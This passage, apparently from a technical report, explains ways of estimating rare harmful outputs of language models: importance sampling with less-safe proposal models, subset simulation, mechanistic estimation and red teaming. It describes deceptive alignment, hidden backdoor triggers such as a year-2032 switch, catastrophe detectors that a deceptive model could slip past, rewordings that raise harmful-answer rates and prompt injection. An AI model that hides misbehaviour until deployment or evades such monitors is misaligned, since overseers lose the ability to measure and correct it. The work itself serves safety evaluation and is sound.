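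The results are promising for known kinds of failure but don't solve the problem of unknown ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new examples of the kinds they had trained on, including the rare attacks and trap-filled maps. A developer would still need a large, varied set of training queries, though small test sets might then be enough for repeated forecasts. The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

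### What a user of these forecasts has to check

The line is accurate only if the estimated query risks are accurate. If a developer samples 100 responses for each of 1,000 queries that all have a true risk of 1%, the highest estimate will probably be 5% or 6% by chance alone, and the line will show a tail that doesn't exist. A grader's false alarms also inflate the estimates. Because the line depends on so few queries, the developer can feasibly resample the ten riskiest many more times and have people read the flagged responses.

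A developer can use existing data to partly check whether the line is straight. With 10,000 tests, the developer can fit the line using 100 of them, forecast the highest risk among the rest, and repeat this with different random subsets. The developer can also fit the line to 20 or 50 points instead of ten; a large change in the forecast suggests a curved tail. Success at this scale is encouraging, but it can't confirm that the line stays straight for the next three orders of magnitude.

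The test queries must also come from the same population as later use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast from live traffic after launch. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Small mismatches between the populations can matter a great deal. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be very similar by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, given enough queries.

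A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the test set includes the riskiest kinds of query. That takes other evidence, such as a deliberate search for new failure modes and an estimate of how many the search has missed. Without that evidence, the developer has only the bound from ordinary testing, which still allows up to 3,000 failures a day after 10,000 tests with no failures.

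## Sampling where failures are common and correcting for it

The straight-line forecast starts from each test prompt's query risk, and estimating a small query risk by ordinary sampling takes many responses. If a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, the developer needs about 10,000 responses to see one harmful answer and about a million to measure the rate to within 10%. Importance sampling can require far fewer. The developer draws responses from a proposal model, an altered, less safe version of the original that fails often, and then corrects for the difference between the two models.

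### The correction

Write p(x) for the probability that the target model (the one under evaluation) gives response x to a certain prompt, and q(x) for the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The query risk is the total probability of all the failures:

Q = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The second form multiplies and divides by q(x), so the value stays the same. But it is now an average over responses from the proposal model, in which each failure counts for its weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The developer can therefore draw n responses from the proposal model and estimate the risk as

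[w(x₁)h(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ)] / n

Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token, and multiplying those gives the probability of a whole response. If the target model writes a certain harmful answer once in a million times and the proposal model writes it once in 500, that answer has a weight of 0.0005. As long as the proposal model can produce every failure that the target model can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions.

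### 500 responses in place of 1.25 million

Suppose the true risk is 0.0001 and the proposal model fails 20% of the time. Ideally, it makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, 2,000, so each one has a weight of 0.0005. About 100 of 500 responses fail, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. The only error comes from chance variation in the number of failures. Relative to the true risk, it is

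√[(1 − 0.2) / (0.2 × 500)] ≈ 9%

Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be as precise.

Real proposal models make some failures much more likely than others, so the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

(relative error)² = [(1 − r)/r + c²/r] / n

Here r is the share of the proposal model's responses that fail, and c is the standard deviation of the weights among those failures, divided by their average. In the ideal case c is zero. The table shows the effect of increasing c while the rest of the example stays the same.

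| Spread of the weights (c) | Relative error with 500 responses | Ordinary responses for the same precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.25 million | 2,500 times |
| 1 | 13% | 556,000 | 1,100 times |
| 3 | 31% | 102,000 | 200 times |
| 10 | 100% | 9,900 | 20 times |

A proposal model that fails constantly can therefore still be a poor one.

### Building and choosing the proposal model

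The best proposal model would write only the target model's failures, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the query risk, so a single response would give the exact risk. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the risk, so the practical aim is to approximate the model.

Angell and colleagues build a proposal model by adjusting the target model's internal activity as it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. A stronger adjustment produces more failures but also moves the proposal model further from the target, which makes the importance weights vary more. Two other settings keep the proposal model closer to the target. One blends some of the target model's token probabilities into every step. The other switches to the target model after the first few tokens, so the rest of the response has the same probability under both models and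 adds no variation to the weights.

To choose the settings, they draw trial responses to a tenth of the requests under randomly selected settings. They weight the harmful responses by how likely the target model would be to write them, then pick the settings that make those weighted responses most probable. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard tool for rare events. It gives one proposal model for each target model, and they use that proposal model for every request. For all the target models they examined, the chosen version had lower error than versions with other adjustment strengths.

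### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the models and harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal model, and most of the resulting estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

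The saving is far less than a factor of 2,500, partly because many of the risks were larger than in the worked example. At a risk of 1%, even an ideal proposal model that fails 20% of the time gives a saving of only a factor of 25. Uneven weights probably explain some of the remaining gap.

The comparison also leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary responses, which is 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The reference figures for the remaining requests are also uncertain. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated risk of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The agreement is therefore good evidence of accuracy for risks above roughly one in 1,000, weaker evidence near one in 10,000, and no evidence below that.

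The method also worked for misbehaviour in response to harmless questions. It estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Its estimates were at least as accurate as those from ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

An independent test was much less favorable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used the method as a baseline for their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 responses at a time and averaged five runs.

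| Type of request | Risk from 10,000 ordinary responses | Importance-sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% |

Ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The likely reason is that the proposal model failed in only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of responses, about as rarely as the target model. On a tiny story-writing model with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the estimates from individual runs also varied somewhat more than estimates from ordinary sampling would have. The correction is mathematically sound, but these results suggest that how much sampling it saves depends heavily on how well each team builds its proposal model.

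Importance sampling can measure much rarer failures when those failures are simple. Yang and colleagues estimated the chance that a particular token appears in a short text, which they could check precisely using the model's own token probabilities. They tested 60 tokens with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. For a typical token, 95% of estimates from 128 responses were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. However, they first had to train each proposal model on 38,400 responses, and the larger of the two target models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. Whether a response helps someone commit a crime is also much harder to define than whether a token appears in it.

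Importance sampling doesn't remove the grader's errors either. In the worked example, the target model almost always refuses and the proposal model refuses 80% of the time, so an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 responses, that error adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. However, a person can reread the flagged responses with the largest weights, since there are few of them.

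### The same request in different words

Because each estimate took less compute, Angell and colleagues could estimate the risk of all 25 rewordings of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's risk at 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. Rewording a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised Phi-4's estimated risk from five in a trillion to 0.15%.

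The smallest of these figures are far too low to check by ordinary sampling, and choosing the highest of 25 estimates favors those that are too high by chance. The researchers confirmed the general pattern with a fresh sample, taking 100 requests and drawing 100 responses to the original and to the rewording with the highest estimate.

| Model | Original requests with at least one harmful answer | Riskiest rewordings with at least one |
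|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of the underlying request. If users chose evenly among the 25 rewordings of the xenophobia request, the average risk would be at least 1.1% even if 24 of them were safe. That is more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

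### Failures that the proposal model rarely or never produces

Suppose the target model's harmful answers come in two kinds, each with a probability of 0.00005. The proposal model still fails 20% of the time, but it produces the second kind only once in 5,000 responses. In about 90% of runs, none of the 500 responses is of the second kind, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true risk. In most of the remaining runs, one such response appears with a weight of 0.25, and the estimate rises to 0.00055. The estimates average out to the true risk, but a developer who runs the method once will probably get one that is too low.

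A developer couldn't tell from the data that a run had missed the second kind of failure. In those runs, all the weights are nearly equal and the calculated error is about 9%, just as in the ideal case. Yang and colleagues make the general point that the observed weights can't establish that the proposal model covers the failures nobody has seen. If the proposal model never produces the second kind, every run gives half the true risk, and larger samples reduce the calculated error without correcting the estimate.

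Liu and colleagues found that proposal-based methods can underestimate failure rates when the definition of failure changes. They prepared the methods to find highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the original threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was within about 3% of the reference. At the lowest threshold, it was 58% too low, and the estimate from another proposal-based method was 61% too low. The samples contained too few of the milder stories that now counted as failures. A developer who widens a safety policy should therefore rebuild the proposal model and draw new responses.

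### Weights on long outputs

The weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of responses needed grows by a factor of roughly e^(0.01T) for responses of T tokens. That factor is about 1.6 for 50 tokens, 150 for 500 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000 tokens.

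Blending in the target model's probabilities limits each token's ratio, but the product of the ratios can still be very large. With an equal blend, each ratio is at most 2, so the product over 100 tokens could be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. Switching to the target model early in the response is more effective, provided the opening words largely determine whether the response is harmful. That is plausible for refusals but much less so for an agent that deletes the wrong database after 200 ordinary steps.

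The published tests are all much shorter than such tasks. Angell and colleagues used single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering, and Yang and colleagues used texts of at most 50 tokens. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include both the answer and the reasoning, which can add thousands of tokens.

### Extrapolating from a blend of two models

A developer can also use a less safe variant without any weights. At each token, the developer blends the target model's and the variant's scores for the possible next tokens, then samples from the result. A blend made mostly of the variant fails often, and the failure rate falls as the target model's share rises. The developer measures the rate at shares where failures are common and extends the trend to the pure target model. If the rate is 50% with a 40% share of the target model, 5% with a 60% share and 0.5% with an 80%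 share, the forecast for the target model is 0.05%.

With Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, the logarithm of the failure rate did fall in a roughly straight line once the rate was below 50%. The test used harmful requests that had produced no harmful answers in 100 tries, and the task was to identify those that would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many responses, and better than importance sampling.

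These results show that the method can separate risky requests from safer ones, which is easier than estimating their risks correctly. The comparison also used the less safe variant directly as the proposal model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The straight line was observed in only one pair of models. If the target model's rare failures differ from the variant's common ones, the line reflects the wrong failures and the forecast is too low.

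### Choosing the inputs instead of the responses

All of these methods take the prompt as given. For the diffuse model, whose one-in-a-million risk is the same on every prompt, an ideal proposal model that fails 20% of the time would produce about 2,000 failures from one response to each of the 10,000 prompts, and the estimate would be accurate to about 2%. The concentrated model fails only on rare trigger prompts, and the 10,000 prompts almost certainly include none, in which case the estimate would be zero. Estimating this model's failure rate requires sampling the trigger prompts.

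Kim and colleagues do this for school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. Their program first fills the blanks at random. Over ten rounds, it makes the values in problems the model gets wrong more likely to appear in the next round. It then weights each wrong answer by how likely its problem was under random filling, divided by how likely the program was to choose it. The program draws at least a tenth of the final problems at random, so no weight can exceed 10. This limit applies to the whole problem, unlike the limit on each token in a blend of two models.

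The method works because failures cluster around particular inputs. On one template, 82% of errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came from problems in which a fraction was 2/7. On another, 81% of errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

The largest saving, for that Gemini template, was 156-fold. In the same setting, the median across 17 combinations of model and template was less than 5-fold, and one combination showed no saving. A "failure" in these tests means that the most common of several answers to the same problem was wrong, and the 156-fold saving used 16 answers per problem. With eight answers the saving was less than 3-fold, and with four there was almost none, because random slips hid the pattern. Users usually see a single answer, so savings in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

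The estimates were still precise enough to separate models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%.

The program can learn only from failures it has already found. If a round produces none, the next round uses the same probabilities. For combinations with no failures in a million problems, Kim and colleagues report only an upper bound of 5.3 in a million at 99% confidence, the same bound that ordinary testing would give. Real conversations are also harder to vary systematically than maths problems with a few blanks to fill in.

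### Reaching a rare event in stages

Subset simulation, which the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, doesn't need to start with a severe failure. It reaches the rare event through a series of milder and more common ones, each of which contains the next:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of reaching the next level from the current one. Factors of about one in ten are easy to measure, and five or six of them multiply to a very small probability.

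Eshra and colleagues built RareTrap on this method. One of their runs estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, writes at least 6,000 tokens in response to a random prompt:

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to those 100 prompts and kept a change only if the response still had at least 492 tokens. This brought the set back up to 1,000. The longest tenth now had at least 1,022 tokens.
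3. They repeated the process from 1,022 tokens, and the next cut-off was 2,243.
4. They repeated it once more. About 23% of the responses in the final set reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.3 in 10,000. The run took 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary tests would produce fewer than one such response on average. Each further factor of ten in rarity requires only 900 more responses, so estimating a probability of one in a million would take about 5,500. But the 1,000 prompts in each later set are derived from just 100, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent ones.

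### What RareTrap found

RareTrap makes each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these into 40 tokens, using the token representations of a small open model. The numbers give every prompt a definite probability and make small changes to it possible, but the resulting prompts are mostly strings of characters from many scripts with no clear request.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for two behaviours that waste computing power. Over-generation usually meant a response of at least 20,000 tokens, and degenerate repetition meant a response made up almost entirely of repeated phrases. Every model showed both behaviours. On the same prompts, the probability of over-generation ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to nearly 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In one response, a version of DeepSeek-R1 generated about 18,000 more tokens after writing that it was confused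 and needed to stop.

For the two commercial models, the researchers tested only over-generation:

| Model and reasoning effort | Response length | Estimated probability | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | at least 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | at least 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | at least 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |

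The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 is hard to interpret because their effort settings differ. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens and the user would have received no text. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, which kept those responses short. As the method moved to longer responses, it increasingly selected prompts that passed the filter, and the blocked share fell to about 30%.

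The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. The average estimate for each case fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual estimates. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons, so an estimate of one in a million would be an untested extrapolation.

The choice of prompts affected the results far more than these random errors did. The researchers report that some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude when they used a different small model to generate the prompts. The largest change in their main results is about 60-fold. Nemotron-Nano-9B's probability of over-generation was 54.5% with prompts based on its own token representations and 0.93% with prompts based on those of Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures can be correct because they refer to different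 populations of prompts. Similarly, GPT-5.4's 1.3% does not imply 130,000 runaway responses in 10 million daily conversations, because few users type random characters.

### Failures without intermediate levels

Subset simulation works well with response length because it can always select the longest tenth of responses to build on. Many serious failures have no such scale, since an agent either deletes important data or doesn't. If 99.9% of tests score zero, the method can't pick out a worst tenth. Repeated scores cause problems even with length. In one RareTrap run on Qwen3-14B, the cut-off stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and the researchers did not report a probability for that run.

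A measure of progress toward the failure can sometimes stand in for severity. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the yes-or-no definition of the failure and guiding the search with a separate signal, such as whether the agent issues a delete command at all. Including many harmless cases in the signal only wastes samples. Missing some routes to the failure is more serious, because the search then moves away from them and the estimate will usually be too low.

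Liu and colleagues look for signs that a response is heading toward failure before it is complete. In their weighted ensemble method, the target model writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals. The method groups the partial responses, copies those that seem likely to end in failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Because the target model writes every token, the method doesn't depend on a proposal model that could leave out a kind of failure. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the responses.

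Precise estimates still require good grouping. On the story-writing model, grouping partial stories by toxicity score was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will end. Grouping by the model's internal activity early on and by toxicity score later was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The gain was modest, and individual estimates still varied by more than the probability being estimated.

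### Who can use these methods

The method of Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights, both to build the proposal model and to calculate probabilities. The most accurate version of weighted ensemble requires the model's internal activity. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators of commercial models often don't. They can still use RareTrap or the method of Kim and colleagues, which need only prompts and responses. So far, though, researchers have used RareTrap to measure wasted computing and Kim and colleagues' method to measure wrong answers to maths problems. To estimate a one-in-10,000 risk of a harmful answer from a closed model, an outside evaluator would currently need the developer's cooperation or enough money for about a million ordinary responses to each prompt.

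## Estimating failure probability from inside the model

Importance sampling and RareTrap have to find some failures before they can estimate how common failures are. If a model fails only on a trigger that no search finds, they give an estimate of zero or no estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work, is trying to calculate the probability from the model's internal workings instead. As a model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. ARC proposes to describe how activations vary across inputs, find the region of values that leads to a failure, and calculate how much probability lies in that region. In principle, this works even if no tested input has produced activations in that region.

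### The catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant, M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A second program, the catastrophe detector C, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. For project descriptions from a reference distribution D, the quantity to estimate is

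P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), where x ~ D

Developers usually reduce this risk through adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause failures and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do. Later users may try things the red team didn't, and attackers may search harder. A model could also behave well only because it suspects that it is in training, which is called deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would occasionally misjudge its situation and misbehave too early. A harmless model would have to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident, which is far less likely. Even a very inaccurate estimate of the failure probability could therefore distinguish the two.

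The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a system's structure can help estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A rough estimate of the three separate rates takes about 3 million samples, whereas estimating the probability of catastrophe by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

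The saving holds only if the three conditions are independent. If one input in 100 million makes all three true, each condition's rate rises by only 1%, but the actual probability is at least 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate. Engineers who multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards can underestimate the probability of failure in the same way.

### Rare tokens in small language models

The first experiments used a much simpler event than a catastrophe. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small language model produces one particular token next when given a random input. They set the temperature to zero, so the only randomness was in the input.

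The models were transformers, the same general design as commercial chatbots, but with only one, two or four layers and activations of 512 numbers. Inputs came from eight distributions, one of which produced strings of hexadecimal characters. Within each distribution, tokens were drawn independently.

To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods under test could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that budget, ordinary sampling has about a 48% chance of producing the most common of these tokens at least once, and a 0.007% chance for the rarest. The estimates of the true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

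Two of the four methods are forms of importance sampling that alter the inputs. Both use gradients, which indicate how changing the input would affect the target token's score. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position separately and favors tokens expected to raise that score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs and favors those that give the target a high score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

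The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or scores on ordinary random inputs. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero.

### Recombining activations

The better activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), has four steps:

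1. Run the model on n random inputs. For each one, record v, the list of 512 activations just before the model turns them into token scores.
2. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists, choose a matrix A for which AAᵀ = Σ, and rescale each list:

   u = A⁻¹(v − μ)

   Every coordinate of u now has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the point nearest the origin at which the target token would win, and let d be the direction towards it, with length 1. Split each u into a part along d and a remainder:

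   u = a + b, where a = (u·d)d
4. Treat the two parts as independent. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, and count how often the target token wins:

   estimate = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target token ]

Pairing every a with every b from the 65,536 runs gives about 4.3 billion combinations. One input might push strongly towards the target token but have an unfavorable remainder, while another has a favorable remainder and no push. Neither produces the token, but the first input's push combined with the second's remainder does, so the estimate is above zero even though the token never appeared in the runs. The computer doesn't have to check every pair, because for a given b, the values of a that produce the target token form a single continuous range. It can sort the a values and count those in the range.

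Step 4 is the weak point because rescaling removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if both parts tend to be extreme on the same inputs, recombining them at random gives too few pairs in which both are extreme.

### Which method won

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD. QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which did little better than guessing the same probability for every token. ITGIS tended to do better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones.

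This ranking depends partly on the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first converted each method's output x to axᶜ + b, using other tokens' true probabilities to help choose a, b and c. This turns an output of zero into b, a sensible guess based on knowledge a developer wouldn't have.

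Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this conversion, using a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

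They also added a new method that works like subset simulation on activations, starting from typical activations and moving in stages towards those that produce the target token. When the penalty was about equal for overestimates and underestimates, this method beat all three others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a heavier penalty for underestimates, QLD beat it, because QLD's errors are mostly overestimates. The new method also assumes independence in the distribution it fits to the activations, and it badly underestimated some tokens on the hexadecimal inputs. Even so, these results make importance sampling's original advantage look less certain, at least for a developer who can't calibrate against known answers.

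### Triggers that no search can find

Wu and Hilton had a different reason to value activation methods, even though importance sampling performed better. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which can be practically impossible. Their example uses SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits and that nobody knows how to reverse. If a model misbehaves only when the scrambled input equals one particular value, neither a red team nor a gradient search will find the trigger. Analyzing the model's internals could still reveal the comparison, and treating the 256 bits as coin flips would then give an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

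A probability that small on random inputs matters only because whoever planted the trigger can send the right input at any time and make the failure certain. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on the same research, describes a less exotic case, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Both are extreme cases of the concentrated model.

Developers could also use such an estimate in training. Wu and Hilton point out that minimizing the estimated probability of a behaviour generalizes adversarial training, because it doesn't require an example of the failure.

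However, following the activations one layer at a time has a basic flaw, which the Alignment Research Center illustrates with a two-layer network. The first layer passes on x and h(x), a scrambled yes-or-no function of x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But a method that models each layer separately doesn't record that the first value was computed from x, so it treats the two values as unrelated coin flips and estimates 50%. The estimation problem is also at least NP-hard, so no known method can efficiently give accurate estimates for every possible network. The center hopes for estimates good enough to reveal a model that causes harm deliberately.

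### Matching and beating random sampling

In 2025 the centre adopted a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator must be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition but roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. If it tries 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 each time, it can count those 100 results, but it needs a structural reason to conclude anything about the other inputs. Ordinary testing relies on the inference this rules out, which a deceptive model would exploit.

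*Competing with sampling* reports a solution to a geometric problem, estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a set of random linear conditions, and partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a fixed function to each number. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were drawn at random from a normal distribution.

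Their method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It tracks cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to approximate the cumulants of each layer in turn, ignoring those above a chosen order. The first-order cumulant at the last layer is the estimated average output.

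The researchers tested networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers of up to 256 units each. At 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four, using the same amount of arithmetic. With eight layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. They prove that for any fixed depth the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough, though the proof covers only certain kinds of fixed function.

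The method can estimate the probability of a rare event if the network's last step is changed to output 1 when a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, because the average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. That many ordinary samples would have a 1% chance of including such an event. The method outperformed every alternative until probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million.

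These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the software.

### From random networks to trained ones

The largest of these networks has fewer than a million weights, while leading commercial models may have trillions. Size is probably a smaller obstacle than training, since the method is more accurate on wider networks. Low-order cumulants capture most of what matters in a random network, but training can make particular high-order ones important, and there are far too many of those to track without knowing which to choose.

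The Alignment Research Center plans to watch the training process, record structure as it forms, and pass this record to the estimator as advice. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of its researchers, the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, argued that any interesting explanation requires solving "capacity allocation", roughly the choice of which details an explanation of limited size should keep, and that nobody knows how to do this. According to a later reply to the post, the current plan no longer seems to need such a solution, but no published result on a fully trained network confirms this yet.

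The Alignment Research Center is offering outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random MLPs, the easier problem (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, the centre's executive director, gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also says that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves simple random maths problems. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

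### Real conversations and harms that need a grader

A method for trained networks would still need a description of the networks' inputs. Independent random tokens and normal distributions have exact formulas, but conversations with a chatbot don't. The *Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning the input distribution from samples while analyzing the model mechanistically. Its reason is that training may have shaped the model to look good, but nothing has shaped users' requests that way. The centre has spent little time on the details of this proposal.

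The definition of failure as a single output token is just as unrealistic. A single token is easy to check, but deciding whether a response would help someone build a weapon requires a grader to judge hundreds of tokens. Wu and Hilton mention a verdict from GPT-4 as an example of a more realistic event. If the grader is a neural network, an estimator can in theory treat the model and the grader as one larger network, but it would then have to track probabilities through every token of the response and through the grader.

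Errors in the catastrophe detector would also carry over into the estimate. The Alignment Research Center says that it doesn't know how to build an adequate detector. Its default proposal is a weaker, trusted model with extra time and the chance to question the stronger one. If that detector raises false alarms on a harmless model more often than a deceptive model behaves catastrophically, even a perfect estimate of how often it flags a catastrophe won't distinguish the two. If it can never detect some catastrophes, a deceptive model could cause only those, and the estimated probability would stay low.

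## Searching for failures and judging what the search missed

Nobody can yet calculate a commercial model's failure probability from its internal workings, and sampling misses failure modes that are rare in the test population. So developers also rely on red teaming, in which people or programs use what they learn from one attempt to plan the next.

One successful attack proves that a failure can happen, but it doesn't give a rate, because the red team chose its inputs for their chance of working. Eshra and colleagues note that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are among prompts from a stated population. A model that a red team breaks in 300 of 1,000 attempts might fail in 1 in 100 ordinary conversations or 1 in 100 million.

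A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on adversarial coverage, or how much of the range of possible attacks or failure modes the search reached. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a certain serious failure mode. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the failure mode if it exists, an empty result lowers the probability that the model has it to 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 47%.

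### How the number of attempts changes the result

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and the formula for seeing at least one failure in repeated tests also applies to repeated attacks. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. Most people who try 100 times would therefore get through, even though the model resists 99% of individual attempts.

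Real success rates usually rise more slowly than this, because some targets are much harder than others. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results for one, ten and 100 attempts at prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) took 100 harmful requests from each of four benchmarks, sent each request repeatedly to four older open-weight models, and counted the requests that produced at least one unsafe response.

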